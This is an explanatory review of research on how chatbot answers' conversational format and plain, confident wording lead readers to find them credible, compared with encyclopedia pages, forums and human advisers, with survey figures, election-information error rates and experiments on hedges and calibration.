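# How the style and confidence of chatbot answers lead people to trust them like an encyclopedia

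## What an authority cue is, and how an encyclopedia differs from a chatbot

An authority cue is a feature of how an answer is presented that readers take as a sign of reliability, whether or not it is one. Correct grammar, an impersonal tone, a precise date and a page laid out like a reference work can all be authority cues. Chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that reply to typed questions in ordinary prose. Their wrong answers can have all the same cues as their right ones.

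Many people now use AI to look things up. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. In the same survey, 42% of all adults searched for information with a chatbot, and 20% got medical advice from one (Pew Research Center chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

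Chatbot answers are sometimes wrong. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots for The Washington Post on addresses in every US county. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT's guide included a US Senate race, although the state had none that year. Readers could have caught the error if they remembered that Missouri had elected one senator in 2022 and the other in 2024, each for six years, or if they took a few minutes to check the state's official list of candidates. Other readers had only the guide, which listed the invented race alongside the other races.

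### Credibility, trust and reliance

Credibility is a reader's judgement that a piece of information is accurate and believable. A Missourian who read the guide and thought it looked right found the Senate race credible, even though it did not exist. In their research review *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) separate three influences on this judgement: the source, the channel and the way the message reads. For chatbots, these correspond to the reputation of the source, the conversational format and the confident wording. Readers can easily confuse the three because they meet them all at once, but each can vary independently. Hovland and Weiss showed in 1951 that the source alone can matter. People judged the same content very differently depending on whether it came from a well-known expert or someone untrustworthy. The untrustworthy source's message also gained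 credibility over time, as people forgot where they had got it.

Trust is broader than credibility. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) adopts a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects good things from it. Someone who relies on a chatbot to keep track of election dates trusts it in this sense, even before it has given any dates.

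Reliance means acting on an answer without checking it. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who copied one of those dates into a diary without checking it would have relied on the answer. This would also have been overreliance, which means acting on a wrong answer. People can rely on a source without trusting it much, for instance when they are in a hurry, so survey questions about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

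The remaining terms describe how sure an answer sounds and how sure it ought to sound. If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" contains a hedge, a phrase that lowers the expressed certainty, and "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" contains a booster, which raises it. (Some papers call these weakeners and strengtheners.) The plain statement is the easiest to overlook as an authority cue because it contains no claim of certainty. Encyclopedias are normally written in plain statements.

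Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a chatbot marks a hundred answers "90% sure" and ninety of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from discernment, which is how well a reader or a model tells correct answers from incorrect ones. A chatbot that is right seven times in ten and marks every answer "70% sure" has perfect calibration but no discernment. Its users know that three answers in ten are wrong but can't tell which ones.

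### When a cue is worth using

Readers rely on cues because checking facts is hard. Most people who look up a registration deadline or a drug's side effects cannot judge the answer themselves, and nobody has time to trace every fact to its origin. Gulati and Oliver note that people can trust something without understanding it, by using mental shortcuts and social signals. Relying on cues can be reasonable. A reader who prefers a carefully edited reference book to an anonymous pamphlet full of misspellings will usually do better than one who ignores the difference.

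Whether a shortcut works depends on how it lines up with the truth, and simple probability makes the condition exact. Suppose that a share *p* of a source's answers is correct, and that an assured tone appears in a share *a* of its correct answers and a share *b* of its incorrect ones. Then the chance that an assured answer is correct is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, this equals *p*, the probability the reader would have assigned without noticing the tone. Suppose, for illustration, that a source is right 86% of the time and sounds assured in 95% of its correct answers. If it also sounds assured in 95% of its incorrect answers, an assured answer has an 86% chance of being right, so the tone adds nothing. If only 20% of its incorrect answers sound assured, the tone is useful, because an assured answer has about a 97% chance of being right and an answer without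 the assured tone has about a 28% chance.

A cue is useful only while it goes along with accuracy. Readers learn their cues from one kind of source and then apply them to another, where the link to accuracy may be quite different. Gulati and Oliver contrast chatbots with industrial machinery, whose operators are formally trained, know roughly what the machine can and can't do, and come to trust it by watching it perform. They argue that trust in a chatbot forms faster and from weaker evidence, because the user notices that the replies are fluent and polite and infers that they are accurate. They argue from earlier literature and report no new experiment, so their paper gives a reason to expect misplaced trust but doesn't measure it.

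### What stands behind an encyclopedia's tone

An encyclopedia is the natural comparison for a chatbot because their prose sounds so similar. They differ in what happens before and after a reader sees a sentence.

A volunteer who writes a sentence on Wikipedia is supposed to cite a published source for it. Other volunteers can then rewrite the sentence, remove it if they find no support for it, or restore an earlier version. A public revision history keeps the successive versions and records which account made each change. Under the site's rules, editors should state uncontested facts directly, without "according to", but present conflicting claims from reliable sources as claims. When editors follow this rule, a plain statement suggests that the people working on the article did not consider the point seriously disputed. Britannica uses professional editors instead of volunteers, and its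 online entries also have a history showing who edited them and when.

The process fails fairly often. Hoaxes have sat on Wikipedia for years, and short articles that few people visit can be very poor. But a failure leaves a record, and a correction reaches every later reader of the page.

Wikipedia did not have its current standing from the start either. In December 2005, when the site was not yet five years old, the journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica's website, without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misreadings of an important concept. The worst pair was on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, with 19 errors in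 Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

Britannica objected and demanded a retraction. It complained, among other things, that the journal had used excerpts in some cases, had taken some material from Britannica's student encyclopedia and yearbook, and had not checked its reviewers' assertions. Nature (2006) conceded these three facts but refused to retract, arguing that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so there was no reason for their mistakes to favour either one. That seems a fair defence of the comparison, but a weaker defence of the absolute numbers of errors, which depended on the reviewers being right. We also can't infer much about either encyclopedia today from 42 science entries from 2005.

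Several reviewers found the Wikipedia article they had read badly structured and confusing, although Wikipedia was not far behind Britannica on accuracy. Readers who judged by polish alone would have underrated its accuracy. Britannica had three errors per article, so an encyclopedic tone did not guarantee a correct sentence, even with professional editors. Michael Twidale, an information scientist whom the journal interviewed, said "we have an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one". Both encyclopedias later corrected some of the entries.

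### What stands behind a chatbot's tone

A chatbot has no article to consult or correct. It runs on a language model, which developers first train on a huge, mostly uncurated body of internet text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). To answer a question, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training, as Huschens and colleagues describe, pushes the model towards answers that human raters rank highly, which also affects their tone. The same procedure produces correct and incorrect deadlines, and nothing in it requires the wording to change when the date is wrong. No editor reads the answer before the user does.

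This also means there may be no single answer to check. If an encyclopedia lists one too many siblings for Mendeleev, all its readers see the same mistake, and one of them may be a historian of science who fixes it. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question can get different answers, and spotting an error in one conversation doesn't fix it in anyone else's.

Chatbots now supply citations that look like footnotes. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers from seven AI services, or roughly ten per answer. These links help a diligent reader check an answer, but they don't replace an editor's review. Schaul and Duncan found that errors in the voter guides often came from the cited websites, which had the facts wrong and appeared to be partly AI-generated.

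On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a policy that forbids using language models to write or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The policy's stated reason is that such text often breaks the site's core content rules. Editors had also complained that the number of problem cases was overwhelming them.

### How often chatbots are wrong

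This matters because even the best chatbots make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without web search or other tools, on 544 questions that most people find simple. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% under a stricter standard, in which each question came in four closely related versions and a model had to answer every version correctly on four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. About half of the shortfall across all the models came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, so asking again can change the answer even when the question is easy.

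These percentages are not error rates for looking up facts. Misreadings of images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers had picked questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The top nine models passed the strict test 83% to 97% of the time on the text-only questions.

Voting questions are closer to what people ask a reference work, and chatbots do worse on them. In Gardner's October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. The rates varied by service, from one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. McQue (2026) covered the problem for NPR a week later in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings,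 according to Bot Mutiny.

Other tests give different numbers, so chatbots have no single error rate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer is a lesser fault than a false one. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert the reporters consulted said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with a search engine did as well. A user who reads a plain sentence about a deadline can't tell from the sentence whether the chance of error is one in ten or one in three.

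A hedge could help with that if wrong answers tended to contain one. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model read a failed response for each question that a model got wrong. It found some expression of doubt, or an alternative answer, in 39% of the cases from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second AI judge found fewer hedges (26%, 10% and 6%) but the same order. Most of the wrong answers therefore had no verbal sign of doubt, and their share is an estimate of *b* in the formula above, the share of incorrect answers that sound assured. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so *a* is unknown, and so is whether these models hedge more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

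## The same text shown as a chatbot answer and as an encyclopedia article

Researchers can separate the effect of a chatbot's conversational format from that of its wording by presenting the same sentences to different groups of people in different formats. If one group finds the sentences more believable than another, the wording can't be the reason. But because the wording stays the same, these experiments can't show whether a more confident answer would have persuaded more people, or a hedged one fewer.

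### Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa with the same errors

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison with an encyclopedia in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They preregistered their predictions and analysis plans for two experiments, which they ran in June and October 2023 with 1,222 people in the UK. Each person received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic, in one of three randomly assigned formats. One group read Wikipedia pages, another watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing out the answers, and the third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking them.

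The researchers wrote the answers themselves by shortening Wikipedia articles and other trustworthy texts. To make the Wikipedia pages, they edited the code of real articles to replace the original text with their own. Bayer (2024), in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, notes that the passages looked like the opening or another part of a full article.

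Half of the answers each person saw were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. Some errors were false facts, and others were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject. One answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them. The topics with errors varied from person to person, so an easy topic couldn't make the accurate answers look better than they were.

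After each answer, people rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it seemed. They rated accurate answers higher overall, so they noticed at least some of the errors. But the format also affected their ratings. In the first experiment, people rated Alexa's answers most credible, followed by ChatGPT's and then Wikipedia's. The smallest gap was between Alexa and ChatGPT, at 0.31 standard deviations, so ChatGPT's lead over Wikipedia was at least that large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person from the higher group gives a higher rating than one from the lower group about 59% of the time. In the second experiment, Alexa and ChatGPT no longer differed significantly, but the static page again came last.

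The effects of format and accuracy were both smaller in the second experiment. Partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for format and from 0.22 to 0.06 for accuracy.

Much of the difference between formats came from the inaccurate answers. In both experiments, people who read the static page had better discernment than people who listened to Alexa. The evidence is weaker for typed chatbot answers. In the first experiment, discernment did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT recordings and the Wikipedia pages (*p* = 0.212, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in five if the format had no effect). After exploring these data, the researchers still predicted that discernment would be lower for the chatbot in the second experiment, and it was (*p*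 = 0.029).

The researchers had dropped two of the six questions between the two attempts. One asked how many bones the human body has, and people who got the answer from Alexa or ChatGPT had rated the inaccurate version slightly above the accurate one. Removing that question should have narrowed the chatbot's gap with the encyclopedia, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap became significant. Still, only one of the two attempts produced a significant result, and that result rests on four short texts.

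The second experiment also tested whether brands mattered by removing the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa from the versions shown to half of the participants. This made almost no difference to the ratings (*p* = 0.973), and the effect of format was about the same with and without the names. So the name "ChatGPT" does not explain why people believed the chatbot's answers. The source's reputation could still have influenced them, because the unbranded page looked like an encyclopedia and the unbranded chat window looked like a chatbot.

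At the end of each experiment, the researchers asked people whether they had looked up any of the facts online while taking part. About 7% said yes in each experiment, with no significant difference between formats. (The researchers excluded these people from the 1,222.) This question was the closest the experiments came to measuring reliance, but nobody had to use the answers for anything, so few people had a reason to check them.

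### Social presence and the limits of the explanation

One possible reason a conversation would make errors harder to notice is social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being rather than a document. People normally assume that someone who answers their question is trying to tell the truth, and they may extend this assumption to a machine that answers in the same way.

In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes an earlier experiment on voice assistants in which people recognised contradictions less often when they heard an answer than when they read it. One answer listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. Utz, who also worked on the experiments with Alexa and ChatGPT, gives two reasons for the difference. A human-like voice creates social presence, and listeners can't go back over a sentence as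 readers can. Typed chatbot answers help to separate these two explanations because they are conversational but can be reread. Anderl and colleagues argue that this combination is why ChatGPT's results fell between those for Alexa and Wikipedia.

They measured social presence by asking, for example, how much people felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. They also asked about processing fluency (how easy the information was to understand) and enjoyment. The average scores, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

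| Measure | Experiment | Voice assistant | Typed chatbot | Encyclopedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | 1 | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Social presence | 2 | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Processing fluency | 1 | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
| Processing fluency | 2 | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Enjoyment | 1 | 4.60 | 4.96 | 5.24 |
| Enjoyment | 2 | 4.32 | 4.99 | 4.53 |

The chatbot scored about a point higher than the encyclopedia on social presence, although its scores were still below the midpoint of 4. The two typed formats were about equally easy to understand, so processing fluency can't explain why people found the chatbot more credible. People reported similar mental effort in every format, although the researchers had expected reading to take more effort than listening.

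The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of format into the parts that pass through each of these feelings and a part that doesn't. Let *c* be the total difference in credibility between the two conversational formats and the encyclopedia. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the differences in social presence, fluency and enjoyment, and let *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ be how much credibility rises with one extra point of each, when the format and the other two feelings stay the same. Then

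*c* = *c*′ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃,

where *c*′ is the part that none of the three feelings accounts for.

All three *b* values were positive. Social presence was higher in the conversational formats, so its term was also positive. Fluency was lower in them, mainly because of Alexa, so its term was negative. The term for enjoyment was negative in the first experiment and not significant in the second. These terms seem to have largely cancelled out, and *c*′ was not much smaller than *c*. Social presence may therefore explain some of the advantage of the conversational formats, but the three feelings together explain little of it.

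Even the part of the effect that passes through social presence may not be causal. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so the formats caused the differences in credibility (*c*) and in social presence (*a*₁). They didn't randomize how much social presence people felt, so *b*₁ is only a correlation. Someone who gives high marks to everything will report more social presence and more credibility, even if neither affects the other. People also rated social presence after they had rated all the answers, so they may have felt the source was intelligent because they found it believable. Anderl and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes. They suggest manipulating social presence directly, for instance by reminding readers that humans wrote the encyclopedia text or by making the voice more mechanical.

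### People trusted encyclopedias most but found chatbot answers more credible

The same participants also rated how trustworthy they found encyclopedias, chatbots and voice assistants in general. They rated encyclopedias highest, with no significant difference between the other two, even though they had found the specific answers least credible on an encyclopedia page. Bayer, who reviewed the research for Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, found the general ratings somewhat reassuring. But they are also the more worrying part of the result, because they suggest that people can know which source deserves more trust and still not use that knowledge when they judge an answer.

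One explanation is that people have to think about reputation when they rate encyclopedias in general, but can rate a passage about Slovenia by whether it sounds right. Each person saw the answers in only one format, so nothing prompted them to compare an encyclopedia with a chatbot while rating the passages. Another explanation is that people expect more of an encyclopedia and mark it down more harshly for an error, which would produce both high trust in encyclopedias and low ratings for faulty articles. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the comparison with general trust was exploratory, so it needs its own test.

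Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*, found a similar disconnect when people used the real tools. They asked 21 people in a university lab to research health questions with both Google and a version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web. Participants could ask follow-up questions until they were satisfied. They trusted ChatGPT more than Google. Their trust in Google correlated with their trust in the information they found with it, but there was no significant correlation for ChatGPT, though a study of 21 people could easily have missed a moderate one. The two tools also gave different information, so people may have trusted ChatGPT more because its answers were better and not because of the format.

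Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, held interviews and focus groups with 14 people about trust. Participants mainly considered whether anyone seemed to be screening the information and whether it seemed complete. They also cared about interactivity and crowdsourcing, which lets many people contribute.

In Penn State's *Q&A*, Jung explains how these reasons differed between the three services. Participants trusted Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, so they expected someone to correct mistakes. They liked the variety of Google's results and its labels on sponsored links. They trusted ChatGPT more because they liked being able to have a human conversation with it.

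The participants trusted Wikipedia because of how its errors get fixed, but they trusted ChatGPT because the exchange was pleasant, which is no evidence that anyone has checked the facts. They did doubt ChatGPT's information, mainly because it came without references. But most of them worked or studied in higher education, where they had heard many warnings about AI, and the study's co-author S. Shyam Sundar calls the sample clearly unrepresentative. Chatbots also provide links more often now than during the study, which may have removed the participants' main objection.

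### False health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, added discussion forum posts to the comparison, which are conversational but involve no AI. They showed 405 people, many of them students, four health texts in Polish. Each person saw the texts as pictures of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post.

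Two of the texts were true, according to a fact-checking service: that warm foot baths can help to reduce a fever, and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. (The evidence for the foot baths is fairly limited.) The other two were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. People rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5, with 3 as the neutral point. The average ratings were:

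| Format | True claims | False claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Chatbot answer | 3.09 | 2.56 | 2.82 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.02 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible readers found the true claims. They rated false claims about 0.4 points more credible in a chatbot answer than in an article, a little under half a standard deviation. Readers of the chatbot answer were therefore worse at telling true claims from false ones. They rated true claims only half a point above false ones, compared with about a full point for readers of the article. The chatbot's false claims still averaged 2.56, which is below the neutral point, so on average people doubted them, but less strongly than readers of the article did.

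The researchers had also predicted that the chatbot's answers would be more credible overall, but the difference of 0.15 between the chatbot and the article across all claims was not significant. If they had looked only at the overall averages, they would have missed the effect on false claims.

People with more chatbot experience didn't seem more skeptical. Among participants who saw the ChatGPT conversation, how often they used language models had practically no correlation with how credible they found the texts (*r* = 0.01).

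Readers were worst at telling true claims from false ones in the forum format, where their ratings of the two differed by just over a third of a point. People write forum posts, so neither an AI label nor a belief that machines are objective can explain why readers rated false claims so highly there. Chats and forums both have conversational back-and-forth, which Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest makes people less vigilant. If they are right, people bring to chatbots a habit they developed by talking to one another, and they would also be less vigilant with a human in a chat window.

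However, the forum also differed from the article in having voting buttons and a username that suggested expertise in health. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have taken the writer for a doctor. If so, the writer's apparent expertise, as well as the conversational format, may have made the forum's false claims more credible. A forum post from a user with no apparent credentials would be a better test of the format's effect.

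The comparison between the chatbot and the article doesn't have this problem, but it has others. The article came with a photograph and sharing buttons, which may have reminded people of the dubious health stories they see online. It was also a news article, not an encyclopedia entry, so the result supports the experiments with Wikipedia pages only indirectly.

### Studies that found no advantage for chatbots

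Two other studies seem to suggest the opposite. In the first, Huschens and colleagues showed 606 people short texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. The texts appeared in ChatGPT's interface, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. The interface made no significant difference to any rating. The median trustworthiness score was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups, and the median competence scores ranged from 4.25 to 4.33.

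Huschens and colleagues may have found no difference between the formats because their texts had no major mistakes. If the chat format works mainly by making people overlook or forgive errors, it should have little effect on texts without them. This fits the Polish experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, where ratings of true health claims didn't depend on the format either. The ratings in the study by Huschens and colleagues were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for any format to do better. Anderl and colleagues instead attribute the result to the conversation being less noticeable. That seems less likely, because although the study used still images, so did the Polish experiment, which found a difference for false claims.

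Their study also varied the wording. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT wrote the other half when asked for a "dictionary article" of the same length. People found the machine-written texts clearer (*r* = 0.26, a small to moderate effect) and slightly more engaging (*r* = 0.13). They also read them in about 5% less time per word and did just as well on the comprehension questions. But they didn't find these texts more competent or trustworthy. Clear prose may therefore increase trust less than one might expect, at least when the facts are right and readers already rate both versions highly.

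In the second study, *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues first ran an experiment on disclaimers. They then gave 1,059 German adults information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a fictional chatbot called ChatAI or from a fictional scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt, on a website where scientists answer questions. People rated the scientist's information as more credible than the chatbot's (5.38 against 4.96 out of 7) and the scientist as a more trustworthy source (5.64 against 5.11). The researchers had expected the chatbot to be more credible, because people often think of machines as objective.

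This is consistent with the finding that brand names made no difference, because ChatGPT is still recognisably a chatbot without its name, whereas Greussing and colleagues replaced the chatbot with a professor. ChatAI also had no track record, so its ratings may be a poor guide to how people see a product they use every day.

The researchers varied the format separately from the source. Half of the people saw the text all at once under headings, and the other half saw it unfold gradually, as in a live chat. Readers found the gradual version more credible, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. They also found its source more trustworthy and more objective, although the researchers had expected a live chat to seem less objective.

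The text about sunscreen was accurate, however, which counts against the idea that the chat format only helps errors go unnoticed. Text that appears gradually may have a small advantage of its own, which would be missing from the studies that used still images. No experiment has yet varied the errors, the gradual typing and the source together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Grokipedia

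A machine-written encyclopedia would allow the reverse test, because it has the format of a reference work without human editors behind each sentence. Elon Musk launched one, Grokipedia, in October 2025, and his company xAI writes it with its own language model. But there don't seem to be any experiments on how much credibility readers give it. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), researchers have mostly compared Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's. The paper cites studies that found Grokipedia's articles much longer and their citations poorer.

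Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Many of Grokipedia's articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. These differences can be hard to notice from a single page. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 US politicians on both sites. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The most liberal politicians' biographies leaned further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

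Grokipedia also shows that a site can still look like an encyclopedia after it stops making corrections. An August 2026 post in Masnick and Moody's series about Grokipedia on the technology blog Techdirt describes an investigation by the website Lawfare. Lawfare's writers suggested a simple addition to the article on SpaceX, that the company had gone public in June. They found that other users had already suggested the same edit, some as early as the day after it happened, and that the requests were still "in review". Grokipedia had basically stopped accepting updates in April, and hardly anyone had noticed.

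An experiment could show people the outdated SpaceX article as a Grokipedia page, as a Wikipedia page and as a chatbot answer. The results from the UK suggest that readers would be better at spotting contradictions on either page than in the chatbot answer. But a missing fact is harder to spot than a contradiction, and readers who trust encyclopedias in general might see no reason to look for missing facts.

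## How readers take hedges, claims of certainty and plain statements

The experiments with chat windows and encyclopedia pages kept the wording the same and changed the format. To test the effect of confident wording, researchers have to keep the format the same and change how sure the answer sounds. Psychologists ran such experiments with human advisers long before people had chatbots to ask, and their results help explain how people respond to a chatbot's hedges and claims of certainty.

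### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated estimates, while the other's were more extreme and overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to a news release from Wake Forest University, the advisers judged 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

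A made-up example shows why preferring the more confident adviser is a poor choice. Suppose two advisers expect the same stocks to rise and are right about 70% of them, but one says "70%" each time and the other says "95%". A common score for such forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the stock rose, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The moderate adviser averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The overconfident one does worse, averaging 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27.

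The students, however, thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that people's confidence often goes along with their accuracy, although the link can be weak and is sometimes missing. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania, for example, will usually hesitate or say so. After a lifetime of talking with such people, a listener has good reason to take a quick, firm answer as a sign of knowledge.

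### When confident advisers lose credibility

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. According to The Psychologist's description of the study, people at first believed a confident witness to a car accident more than an unconfident one. After learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

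MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from further experiments with accident witnesses that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well a witness's confidence matches how often they are right. They then rely on that evidence instead. On this view, confidence gives a speaker extra credibility at first, but the speaker loses it after a mistake.

Sah and colleagues wanted to explain why the overconfident financial adviser did so well and the overconfident witness so badly. They suspected that it depended on how easily people could check whether each was right. In their first study, 184 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound range and was either about 95% or about 30% confident in it. For the first five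 photographs, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong, by two to four ranges, for others. Participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants rated the confident, inaccurate ones low on credibility.

In the second study, the researchers either withheld information about the advisers' accuracy or charged for it. Confident advisers now influenced people whether or not the advisers were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested people were in buying data on the adviser's record, which could have shown that the confidence was unjustified.

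Most chatbot users are more like the participants in the second study than those in the first, because nobody tells them the true answer after each question and checking takes time. A voter who gets a wrong registration deadline may find out weeks later or never, and may not remember how sure the chatbot sounded.

### People dislike "I'm not sure" more than they dislike uncertainty

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event and then made a forecast. Participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty, according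 to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that people didn't like it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested advice that included confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In all but one of the studies, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

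A likely reason is that "I'm not sure" describes the adviser's ignorance, while "there's a 60% chance of rain" describes the weather, and even the best forecaster in the world might say it. This distinction matters for chatbots because many of the questions people look up have a settled answer. When a chatbot says that the capital of Mauritania is "probably Nouakchott", the word "probably" can only mean that the chatbot doesn't know. The studies of forecasts may therefore make hedging look less damaging than it is for a factual question.

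*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) offers some support for this. Reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy mental effort, leaned more towards the overconfident adviser.

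### Plain statements in the Marvin game

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to such phrases from an AI. They built a trivia game around a fictional agent called Marvin, with questions about little-known capitals, such as Palau's.

In the first version of the game, 25 people in the US each saw 106 questions. Each question was followed by only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", without the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They were unlikely to know the capital, so they had little except the opening to base that choice on. The researchers chose openings that GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models often produced when asked to express how sure they were.

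People relied on a chatbot called Marvin 89% of the time when it claimed certainty, as in "I'm certain", and almost as often (86%) when it made a plain statement, such as "The answer is...". When it hedged, they relied on it about 10% of the time.

This result matters most for everyday use because chatbots mostly produce plain statements. When the researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions without asking about certainty, only about 5% of the answers contained any hedge or booster. Chatbot answers therefore seem authoritative largely because they express no doubt, and removing every "definitely" from them would probably change little.

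The game may overstate the effect. Participants saw plain openings mixed in with dozens of hedged ones. If Marvin says "maybe" when unsure, participants can reasonably infer that it is sure of an answer without "maybe". Users of a chatbot that almost never hedges don't have this reason to trust a plain answer, and the experiment had no group who saw only plain statements. Looking things up was also easier in the game than in life because participants only had to say that they would do it later, so real users may rely on hedged answers more than 10% of the time.

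The wording within each category mattered too. These are some of the openings and how often people relied on them.

| Opening of Marvin's reply | Relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
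| "I know it's" | 100% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences aren't meaningful. But 17 people relied on "likely" and only six on "probable", which most dictionaries treat as near-synonyms. People agreed about the most and least confident phrases but split over the ones in the middle, which is a problem for anyone who wants a chatbot to express moderate confidence in words.

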